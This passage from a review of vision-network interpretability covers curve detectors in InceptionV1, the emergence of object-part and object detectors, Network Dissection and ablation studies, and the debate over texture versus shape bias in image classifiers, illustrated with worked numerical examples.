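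In the same drawings, tiny changes in a curve's angle or curvature, barely visible to a person, could move the activation by several standard deviations. The team therefore calls the curve detectors fragile, and it found the same problem in edge detectors as early as the second layer. It suspects that changes to individual pixels could have even worse effects. The curve detectors respond to many kinds of curve but do not measure them precisely or reliably.

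### How the network computes a curve

The curve detectors in 3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in 3a. Olah and colleagues found that the weights between an early curve detector and a later one that faces the same way include positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. The later unit therefore responds to small pieces of curve that run in the right direction at each point along its arc. The weights from early detectors that face the opposite way are negative all along the arc.

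A toy detector illustrates the idea. It is much simpler than the real circuit and checks only the angle of an edge at five points along an arc. For an arch, the expected angles from left to right are −60, −30, 0, 30 and 60 degrees, counted clockwise from horizontal. The score is the sum, over the five points, of

cos(2 × angle error)

This gives 1 for an edge at the expected angle, 0 for one 45 degrees off, and −1 for one 90 degrees off. The factor of 2 is there because an edge turned by 180 degrees looks the same.

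| Input | Angles at the five points | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | −60, −30, 0, 30, 60 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 |
| All horizontal edges | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 1 |
| Opposite curve | 60, 30, 0, −30, −60 | −0.5 − 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 | −1 |

After a ReLU, the toy detector responds strongly to the matching curve, weakly to straight edges and not at all to a curve that bends the other way, much like the real units. The score also falls to 0 if every edge in the matching curve turns by 45 degrees. Similarly, the activation of 3b:379 before the ReLU is near zero for some curves about 45 degrees from its preferred angle, and most negative for curves further away.

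The real units also have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues do not understand, so an explanation of only the large weights could leave out something important. One way to check is to build a detector from the explanation alone. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of an artificial detector by hand. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers.

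The hand-built network turns edge filters into rough lines, rough lines into better lines and early curves, and those into full curves. Its curve detectors respond to drawn curves roughly as the originals do across a range of sizes and angles. In his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of the work, Rohin Shah writes that the hand-built network has around 50,000 parameters, and that the researcher who set them did not look at the original network. Explaining so many weights was possible because many units are rotated copies of one another. Shah estimates that this reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

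The replica is strong evidence that the team understands how the network computes the shape of a curve. But Shah notes that, unlike the original, it doesn't handle different colours and textures well, so it lacks some of the generality the team claims for the real units.

Later layers use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces. The evidence for this comes from the weights, which do not show how removing the curve detectors would affect the final label. Olah's talk reports an ablation of a different unit, a detector for right-facing heads and necks. After the team removed it, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

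### From ten detectors to one continuous structure

The ten curve detectors do not cover every angle equally well. A plot of their responses to curves at all angles shows two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units, which respond to curves in two very different directions, partly fill these gaps. These double curve detectors could be genuine features or a result of superposition.

Gorton used sparse autoencoders to look for features spread across several units, and the results support the second explanation. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and new ones filled several of the gaps. One double curve detector, 3b:359, split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and one that still combined them. The combined feature was the one that weakened at a higher sparsity penalty, which suggests that it came from a flaw in the method.

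Even this list may be incomplete. Layer 3b consists of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton initially searched only the branch with 5×5 filters. A later experiment on the whole layer showed that many features are spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight there.

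Fel and colleagues argue that the units and Gorton's features are different views of one continuous structure, so they think it is a mistake to count separate curve detectors. They argue that their single curve block captures the whole structure. A curve's position in the block shows which way it faces.

They measured how the block's contribution m changes as a drawn curve turns through an angle θ. Because a full turn returns the curve to its starting point, m follows a closed loop, which they split into repeating patterns called harmonics:

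m(θ) = m₀ + (a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ) + (a₂ cos 2θ + b₂ sin 2θ) + (a₃ cos 3θ + b₃ sin 3θ) + …

Here m₀ is the average, and each a and b is a direction in the layer's activations. The terms in θ account for 59% of the variance and repeat every 360 degrees, so they distinguish a curve from the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. The terms in 2θ account for 18% and repeat every 180 degrees, so they are the same for both curves. This may explain why some curve detectors respond to curves facing in two opposite directions. The terms in 3θ account for 12% and repeat every 120 degrees, bringing the total for the three harmonics to 89%.

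The two accounts are more compatible than they may seem. Suppose four units respond most strongly to curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with activations that follow the positive half of a cosine. Their activations are (1, 0, 0, 0) for a curve at 0 degrees, about (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) at 45 degrees and (0, 1, 0, 0) at 90 degrees. As the curve keeps turning, the four activations change smoothly and return to their starting values, so separate detectors with overlapping ranges already form a continuous loop.

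The harmonics alone also don't show that the network treats direction as a single quantity. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that enough harmonics can describe any representation, so they compared their result with a random baseline and found it was far from random. However, detectors with broad, smooth responses would also put most of the variance into the first few harmonics. The block covers the gaps between the ten units, but whether later layers use a curve's position in the block is still unknown.

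### Similar features in monkeys and other networks

Neurons in monkeys also detect curves. In area V4, a middle stage of visual processing, they respond to the curvature of an object's boundary at a particular place on the object. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) studied the units of an image classifier as if recording from neurons. Many units preferred a particular boundary curvature wherever the shape appeared in the image, and some were nearly as selective as exemplar V4 neurons. The photographs that most activated some of these units, especially those in the middle layers, were consistent with a preference for object boundaries.

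The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 are not necessarily direct counterparts of V4 neurons. Fel and colleagues liken layer 3b's representation of a curve's direction to those in the earlier visual areas V1 and V2. They predict that the more detailed V4 code, which combines curvature with its position on the object, will appear in deeper layers.

*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used features from 23 convolutional networks, trained on different tasks, to predict how individual neurons in visual areas V1 and V4 respond to photographs. Features from networks trained to classify images predicted V4 best, while the choice of task mattered less for V1. Other tasks still explained some aspects of V4 that individual classification tasks did not. Accurate predictions don't show that the brain and the network contain the same detectors,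 because a combination of network features can predict a neuron that no single feature matches.

Olah and colleagues also make the broader claim that similar features and connections form in different networks and on different tasks, which they call universality. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1. They also saw some of the same low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. In 2020 they described this evidence as anecdotal. Two units can respond to the same photographs for different reasons, as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies might. They therefore wanted researchers to show that both the features and the weights that produce them match across networks.

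*High-Low Frequency Detectors* comes closer to that standard. It reports these units in four networks, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, the weights again combine one input for fine patterns with another for coarse ones. The networks therefore match in how they compute the feature as well as in what activates it.

All of these networks are convolutional, but *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also found curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to pass information between them. Each detector responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover the full range of angles. This makes it less likely that curve detectors are merely a by-product of convolution.

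*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared many more models, 162 in total. It summarised each model's representation of images in 50 dimensions and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. It found interpretable dimensions that the models share. These dimensions summarise a model's representation as a whole, so the result supports the general idea of universality but doesn't show that particular detectors, or the weights behind them, recur.

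The evidence for universality is strongest for simple features in networks trained on varied photographs. Universality may not extend to every task. Olah notes that some networks trained to play Atari games seem to have mostly failed to learn features that correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

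## Object parts in networks trained to label images

In the expected order of features, parts such as wheels and heads come between simple shapes and whole objects. AlexNet and InceptionV1 both have units that respond to heads or legs, but a few examples don't show how common such units are. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari counted them in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016). They searched for units that detect each part on a list, then asked people what each unit responds to.

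### Turning a unit into a part detector

The study's main network was a version of AlexNet trained first to label ImageNet photographs and then to detect 20 kinds of object, such as cars and cats. The researchers took their list of parts from PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which people outlined the parts of each object. They dropped very small and very rare parts, which left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. They did not use the outlines to train the network.

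To test a unit as a detector of car wheels, the researchers ran the network on cropped photographs of cars and found every position where the unit's activation peaked. They treated each peak as a predicted wheel, with higher peaks counting as more confident predictions. The unit's receptive field gives a rough box for each predicted wheel, but in layer 5 this box is always square and covers most of the car. So for each pair of unit and part, they fitted a small linear model that moves and resizes the box based on the peak's position and the activations around it.

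They then compared the adjusted box with the box around a real wheel:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

A guess is correct if the overlap is at least 0.4. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels square and one sits 40 pixels to the right of the other. They share 6,000 pixels and together cover 14,000, so the overlap is 6,000/14,000, or 0.43, and the guess is correct. If the shift is 50 pixels, the overlap is 0.33 and the guess is wrong.

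The final score, average precision, is high when a unit finds many wheels with few false alarms. Roughly, the guesses are ranked from most to least confident, and each wheel gets the share of guesses that were correct up to the point where it was found. A wheel the unit missed gets 0. The score is the average over all the wheels. If there are two wheels and the ranked guesses are right, wrong and right, in that order, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 83%.

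One unit may detect only wheels seen from the side, so the researchers also combined units by pooling their detections. Layer 5 has 256 units, far too many to try every combination, so they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random combinations. In each of 100 rounds, it favours those with the highest average precision, mixes them and makes random changes.

### A third of the parts emerge

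Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as emerged if the best combination of layer-5 units scored above 30%, which they call a generous threshold. Only 34 of the 105 parts passed. The test was also favourable because it used photographs from the network's own training set and hid everything outside the object. The best single unit for each part scored 6.1% on average without adjusted boxes and 19.0% with them. Combining units raised the average to 24.2%.

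Scores ranged from 72.3% for horses' torsos and 59.1% for cats' heads to 2.6% for people's feet. Larger parts generally scored higher. Results were much better when false alarms were ignored, with some combination finding more than half of the examples for 71 of the 105 parts. Many units therefore respond to a part but also to a lot of other things.

Even some of the 34 successes may be due more to the box adjustment than to the units. With it, a single first-layer unit, which covers only 11 pixels across, scored 48.7% on horses' torsos and 73.0% on the bodies of bottles. A unit that small can't recognise a torso, so the linear model has probably learned where a torso usually lies in a cropped photograph of a horse. The evidence that units detect parts is much stronger for people's heads, where the best single unit scored 6.6% in layer 1 and 58.2% in layer 5.

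### The units that matter most

For the second count, two annotators looked at the ten photographs of each kind of object that most activated each layer-5 unit, and judged whether the active regions showed the same thing in at least seven of them. On average, 7% of the 256 units, or about 18, responded consistently to a part of a given object. Another 3% responded to background such as grass, and about 10% to something else, including colours, textures, pieces of parts and groups of parts. Most of the rest showed no consistent pattern. One unit responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats.

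This method matched units to 59 of the 105 parts, and to 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, such as bicycle spokes and animals' bellies. The standard was easier to meet because the annotators saw only the strongest activations and false alarms elsewhere did not count.

The researchers then switched off each unit in turn and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. Only about nine units per class had a clear effect. Switching off those nine lowered the average score from 69.2 to 20.6, while switching off the other 247 or so lowered it only to 40.4. Of the units that mattered most, 40% responded to parts and another 30% to other consistent patterns, mostly pieces or groups of parts.

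Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier researchers thought part detectors were common. Someone who examines the units that matter for a class will find that about four in nine respond to parts, although few units do overall. But this doesn't fully account for the pictures from Zeiler and Fergus, who chose their units at random. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' second explanation is that earlier researchers looked at only a few strong activations.

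They also blacked out each part in the photographs and measured the fall in the class score. Parts whose removal mattered more also tended to have better detectors, with a correlation of 0.65, which the paper presents as confirmation that networks learn the parts that help them recognise objects. But size could explain most of this. Blacking out a larger part removes more of the picture, and the correlation between size and the fall in score was 0.87. The correlation between size and detector quality was 0.7. The standard formula for removing the influence of size gives:

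(0.65 − 0.7 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12

So these figures show little sign of a link among parts of similar size. Size alone does not explain which parts have good detectors, since the wheels of bicycles and motorbikes and the heads of people are fairly small and still have them.

### Depth, architecture and task

The researchers repeated the first test on networks with other designs and training. The table shows the average score over all 105 parts, using the best combinations of units. VGG16 is deeper than AlexNet, and its columns give scores for the last layer in each of its final three blocks.

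| Network | Training | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels, then object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | Object detection only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| AlexNet | Scene labels only | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet labels, then object detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet labels only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

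Scores rise with layer depth in every network, though barely in the one trained on scenes. AlexNet scores almost as high when trained only on image labels as it does after further training on object detection, so a network can learn about object parts without training on object locations. Training only on object detection gives a lower score, probably because the detection dataset is small.

A deeper network does not always learn to detect more object parts. VGG16 detects more parts than AlexNet after training on object detection, but not when both are trained only on ImageNet labels. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that better performance matters more than depth, but VGG16 also classifies images more accurately than AlexNet, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the pattern.

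### Objects in networks trained to name scenes

A network trained to label scenes has less need to learn the parts of a horse, but recognising the whole horse may help it. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared a network trained to label 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets, with one of the same design trained on ImageNet. For each unit, online workers looked at the 60 images that activated it most, named what the images had in common and marked the exceptions.

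The scene network had more units for objects than the ImageNet network, although it was trained without object labels. In its last convolutional layer, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, with each of the six responding to a different type of lamp. The ImageNet network had more units for object parts. Both networks therefore learned components of the categories they were trained to label, but the ImageNet network also had many units for whole objects, including 15 for dogs.

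The scene network tended to have more units for objects that distinguish one scene from another. The number of units for each object correlated more strongly with the number of scenes for which the object was the best identifier (0.84) than with how often the object appeared in photographs (0.54).

To find out which objects the scene labels depended on, the researchers repeatedly removed the region of a photograph that mattered least to the label, until the network got the label wrong. The last remaining regions included the bed in 87% of bedrooms and walls in 28%. This shows that the network needs the bed to label the scene correctly, but not that it relies on any particular bed unit. The researchers also found that 115 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer did not detect objects, and they acknowledge that the network may use textures or parts as well.

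### Network Dissection

Asking people about every unit is slow, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the process. They assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. For each unit, the method marks the regions where its activation is in the top 0.5%, then compares them with the labelled regions:

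overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

The pixels are added up over the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector for the concept with the highest overlap if that overlap is above 0.04.

This threshold is low, since two regions of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to meet it. It is still far above chance. If a unit's responses and a concept each covered 0.5% of the pixels, a unit that responded at random would score about 0.0025. A unit that meets the threshold therefore has a real connection with the concept, but it may miss most examples and respond to many other things. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues required ten times as much overlap for each individual guess. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but this difference helps explain how one method can find many detectors and the other few.

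The method found mainly colour and texture detectors in early layers, and more object and part detectors in later ones. Among networks trained with labels, deeper networks had detectors for more concepts, and networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than those trained on ImageNet. Networks trained without labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that people could interpret 194 of the 256 layer-5 units in an AlexNet trained on scenes, and classed 114 of these as objects and only 16 as parts. For these 194 units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written.

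Zhou, Bau and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network further on scenes and tracked how its units changed. Just over half of the layer-5 units still detected the same concept afterwards. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, which suggests that the network reused its response to a similar colour or texture.

### Testing whether the network uses these units

A unit can match snow without helping the network identify a ski resort. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether units help by switching them off in a VGG16 trained to label 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, while units two layers earlier matched 25 kinds of part.

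For each scene, the team switched off each unit in turn and ranked the units by how much the network's accuracy fell. They then tested groups of units on new photographs. For ski resorts, the task was to tell them from all other scenes, with chance accuracy at 50%. The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units switched off | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
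|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across all the scenes. Switching off the 20 most important units for a scene lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while switching off the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

These results are strong evidence that the network uses the units, but weaker evidence that it uses the concepts of snow and trees, because a unit that matches snow might be responding to smooth white surfaces.

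The table also shows that overall accuracy is a poor test of a unit that serves only a few classes. Without the 20 units for ski resorts, the network could barely recognise a ski resort, yet its accuracy over all scenes fell by only 0.7 percentage points. This helps resolve an apparent conflict with Morcos and others, who doubted that easily understood units matter much. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) notes an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others.

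### Whether to count single units

Some researchers doubt that units like these should be called detectors. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs…?*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined an AlexNet unit that seemed to detect monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, well above the 75% standard used for the scene network. But the dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 were only about 5% of the total, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. At a lower activation threshold that included more monarchs, over 99% of the images that passed showed something else.

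The last figure sounds worse than it is, because monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the images. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found a unit that distinguishes aeroplanes from other ImageNet classes with 85.6% accuracy when the two groups are weighted equally. Only two of the 1,000 classes are aeroplanes, so if the unit is equally accurate on both groups, in a set with one image per class it would pick out about 1.7 of the 2 aeroplanes and 144 of the 998 other images. The unit carries a lot of information about aeroplanes, but the network could not identify one from this unit alone.

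Gale and colleagues accept that the choice of standard is partly a matter of terminology, and that these units respond to features more common in one class than in others. Their evidence counts against the idea that one unit identifies one object, but it doesn't rule out that units contribute to recognition together.

Agrawal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of a few layer-5 units in AlexNet, then added more units to see how many were needed to recognize each class. For most classes, about 30 to 40 of the 256 units were enough to reach 90% of the performance achieved with all of them. The person class needed only 15, while cows and sofas needed 100. These results show how many units hold information that a new classifier can decode. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues got a lower figure, about nine units per class, because they switched units off to find the ones the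 existing network relies on most.

If information is spread over several units, a single unit may be no more meaningful than any other direction in the layer. In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 layer-5 units of an AlexNet trained on scenes with 256 random mixtures of them that preserved all the information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units. In a similar test, Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the later layers on random mixtures and got 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained them on the original units. Units therefore match concepts that people can name far more often than random directions do, even though the network can do its task about as well without such matches.

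But random directions are a weak baseline, so the test doesn't show that units match concepts better than directions chosen for the purpose, such as those a sparse autoencoder finds. The PASCAL-Part count is also limited, because it pools detections from several units but never subtracts one activation from another. It would therefore miss a part represented the way A − B represents lettering in the toy car network. The 34 parts include only those that single or pooled units detect, and the network may represent others along untested directions.

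Newer work extends the search for object parts beyond individual channels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any part of a network that yields a single number for each input, which includes individual channels, directions in activation space and sparse-autoencoder features. Researchers can score all of these against the same labelled object parts.

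## Texture, local shape and global shape in image classifiers

A network can detect wheels, frames and saddles and still not recognise a bicycle by its overall shape. Whether it uses the overall shape depends on how its later layers combine the detected parts. Suppose the score for "bicycle" is 2 points for every wheel, 1 for a frame and 1 for a saddle, wherever they appear. A photograph of a bicycle scores 6, but so does a heap of the same parts, and five loose wheels score 10. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) uses the example of five unconnected wheels to describe classifiers that ignore arrangement.

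Texture is a pattern with roughly the same statistics throughout a region, such as fur or brickwork. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar definition, which counts a picture filled with bottles as a texture even though a single bottle has a shape. Local shape means the contours within a small part of an object, such as the curve of an ear. Global shape is the arrangement of contours across the whole object. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to local shape, as do many units that respond to object parts. Finding such units in a network doesn't show that it is sensitive to global shape, such as whether the ears are on top of the head.

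### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge built a classifier, BagNet, that cannot use global shape. They took ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that even the last convolutional layer has receptive fields of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The network computes a list of features fᵢ for each patch i, and the score for a class c is an average over all N patches:

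score(c) = (1/N) × (w_c · f₁ + w_c · f₂ + … + w_c · f_N)

Here w_c is the list of weights for that class. Reordering the patches doesn't change the average, so the network has no information about where each patch is in the image.

BagNet's top five predictions included the correct ImageNet label 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% of the time with 17-pixel patches. The 17-pixel result is about the same as AlexNet's, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. BagNet's results show that most ImageNet photographs can be classified without any global shape.

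The formula also makes it easy to see which patches produced a label. The score for flamingos came mainly from beaks, and the score for book jackets from printed text. For the tench, a large fish, the strongest evidence often came from fingers in front of a greenish background, because many of the photographs show someone holding one up. Beaks and fingers are pieces of local shape, so BagNet's success shows that small features are enough to classify images, but not that those features are textures.

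Ordinary networks could still work differently from BagNet. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on images that an algorithm had scrambled into textures, and its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these images very hard to recognise. The test favoured the network, because the algorithm preserves statistics of a network's own activations. In another test, they masked several distant patches, first one at a time and then all together. If a network simply adds up evidence, the loss from masking the patches together equals the sum of the separate losses. This was roughly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks, so the comparison with BagNet is weaker for those networks.

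### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know which cue decides the label when shape and texture disagree. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The researchers used only source images that all four networks had classified correctly, so the networks could recognise both cues separately. They then calculated

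shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network with the well-studied curve detectors, and it chose the texture category more than twice as often as the shape category.

The shape-bias formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and there can be many of them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that their ResNet-50 gave the shape category for 11.7% of these images and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, but it gave neither category for the other 39.9% of images.

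Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the architecture does not make this texture bias inevitable. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which makes texture nearly useless for predicting the label, and trained ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. BagNet could not adapt in the same way. With 9-pixel patches, its top five predictions included the correct label for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones, even after training on them.

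### Silhouettes and scrambled outlines

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) got a less clear-cut result from a similar test in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They filled each of 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples, and showed them to VGG-19. Its top prediction was the correct shape for 5 images and the correct texture for 4. It gave the texture category a higher probability than the shape category for 23 of the 40 images. Shape had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. A later paper by the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, says the networks in this experiment classified by texture, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

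In their most informative experiment, Baker and colleagues used plain black silhouettes, which have no surface texture. They took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept many of the local edges. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before, so the networks must have been using pieces of outline. When the researchers instead kept the global shape and altered the contour locally, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. They concluded that these networks have access to local shape but not global shape.

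### How training images change the result

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of large letters made of small copies of another letter, to identify either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the researchers looked for the cause of the texture bias in how networks are trained on ImageNet.

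One cause of texture bias was cropping. Standard training uses random crops that may cover as little as 8% of the photograph, and such a crop often cuts off most of an animal's outline while leaving plenty of fur. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Using larger random crops, distorting the colours, adding blur and noise, and training for longer together raised it to 62.2% without any repainted images, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

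They also found that the networks held more information about shape than their classifications reflected. A linear probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape category of cue-conflict images 77.9% of the time and the texture category 65.6% of the time (chance was 6.25%). The probe accuracy for shape then dropped in the layers that produce the label. Shape was therefore decodable but little used. The probe may have identified the category from local pieces of outline, so this result isn't evidence that the network represents global shape.

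### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict test has three faults. First, it does not isolate texture, because an image that combines a boat's shape with a chair's texture also contains recognisable pieces of chair and the chair's colours. Second, style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so the texture category fills much more of the image than the shape category. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

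*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for the second fault. Removing the texture from the background of cue-conflict images consistently raised shape bias across 86 networks, by about as much as training on repainted photographs did. Background texture may also help explain why Baker and colleagues, whose textures stayed inside the silhouette, found only a slight preference for texture. The effect of the icons is unknown. Burgert and colleagues used written labels instead, but in an experiment without conflicting cues.

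Their own method removes one cue and measures how much accuracy is left:

relative accuracy = accuracy without the cue / accuracy on the original images

The researchers cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to remove global shape, then did the same with a 6×6 grid to remove local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs into 16 categories.

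| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

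The standard ResNet50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. With newer training, which used more passes through the data and more varied distortions, the same architecture kept 62% without local shape. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, came closest to people. But EfficientNet kept only 24% despite newer training methods and a very large dataset, so such methods do not always help.

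Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the same seams on unshuffled images. With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% after shuffling. The version with newer training kept 55% and 34%. So the seams alone lower accuracy a lot, but they don't explain the whole loss or the benefit of newer training.

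### Whether this refutes the texture claim

The results count against the narrow claim that standard classifiers depend mostly on fine surface patterns. They are much weaker evidence against the broader claim that small local features matter more than global shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a field of repeated bottles as texture, while Burgert and colleagues would class much of what identifies those bottles as local shape, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues also attributed the texture bias to the ImageNet training data rather than to anything inherent in convolutional networks. Burgert and colleagues likewise find that the data matter, since networks trained on aerial photographs relied more heavily on texture.

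The two tests also measure different things. Suppose an object's usual texture adds 5 to its class score, its shape adds 3, and the best rival class scores 2. Without texture, the correct class still wins by 3 to 2, so accuracy doesn't fall. But for a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" beats "cat" by 5 to 3, so this imaginary network would have a shape bias of 0%. A real network could also show both results.

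The 80% and 28% scores may also not be comparable. By the researchers' own measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, so the shuffle removed much more of its target cue. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet50 had classified them with high confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which require much finer distinctions, average relative accuracy was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape still did more harm, as it did in 88% of the classes, but removing texture lowered accuracy considerably more than in the main results. The scoring rule also mattered. The main results counted an answer as correct only if the network gave that category a probability above 0.5. When the researchers took the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet50's score without local shape rose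 from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, almost the same as people's.

The shuffling test can't separate local shape from local features in general, either. In an image 224 pixels wide, each piece of a 6×6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel window fits inside one piece at only 5 of every 37 horizontal positions, and likewise vertically, so about 2% of windows avoid a seam. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches could therefore lose a lot of accuracy in this test, even though it doesn't use the arrangement of its patches.

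People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle, and the standard ResNet50 kept 83.2%. People probably did well because a piece 75 pixels wide often contains a whole face or wheel, which is enough for a person to choose among 16 categories. Their smaller loss therefore isn't good evidence that they rely on global shape less than the network does. For the same reason, a network that scores higher after shuffling may only be better at recognising fragments. To find out whether a network uses global shape, researchers need images that can't be identified from their fragments.

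### Joining edges into contours

Recognising a shape from its outline requires a network to connect edges that are far apart. AlexNet can learn to link separate short edges into a contour, even though it lacks the feedback or sideways connections between units that many neuroscientists thought this needed. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez found that AlexNet did poorly on this task at first, but after further training on it, accuracy in the deeper layers was consistently above 90%, with a peak of 94.3%.

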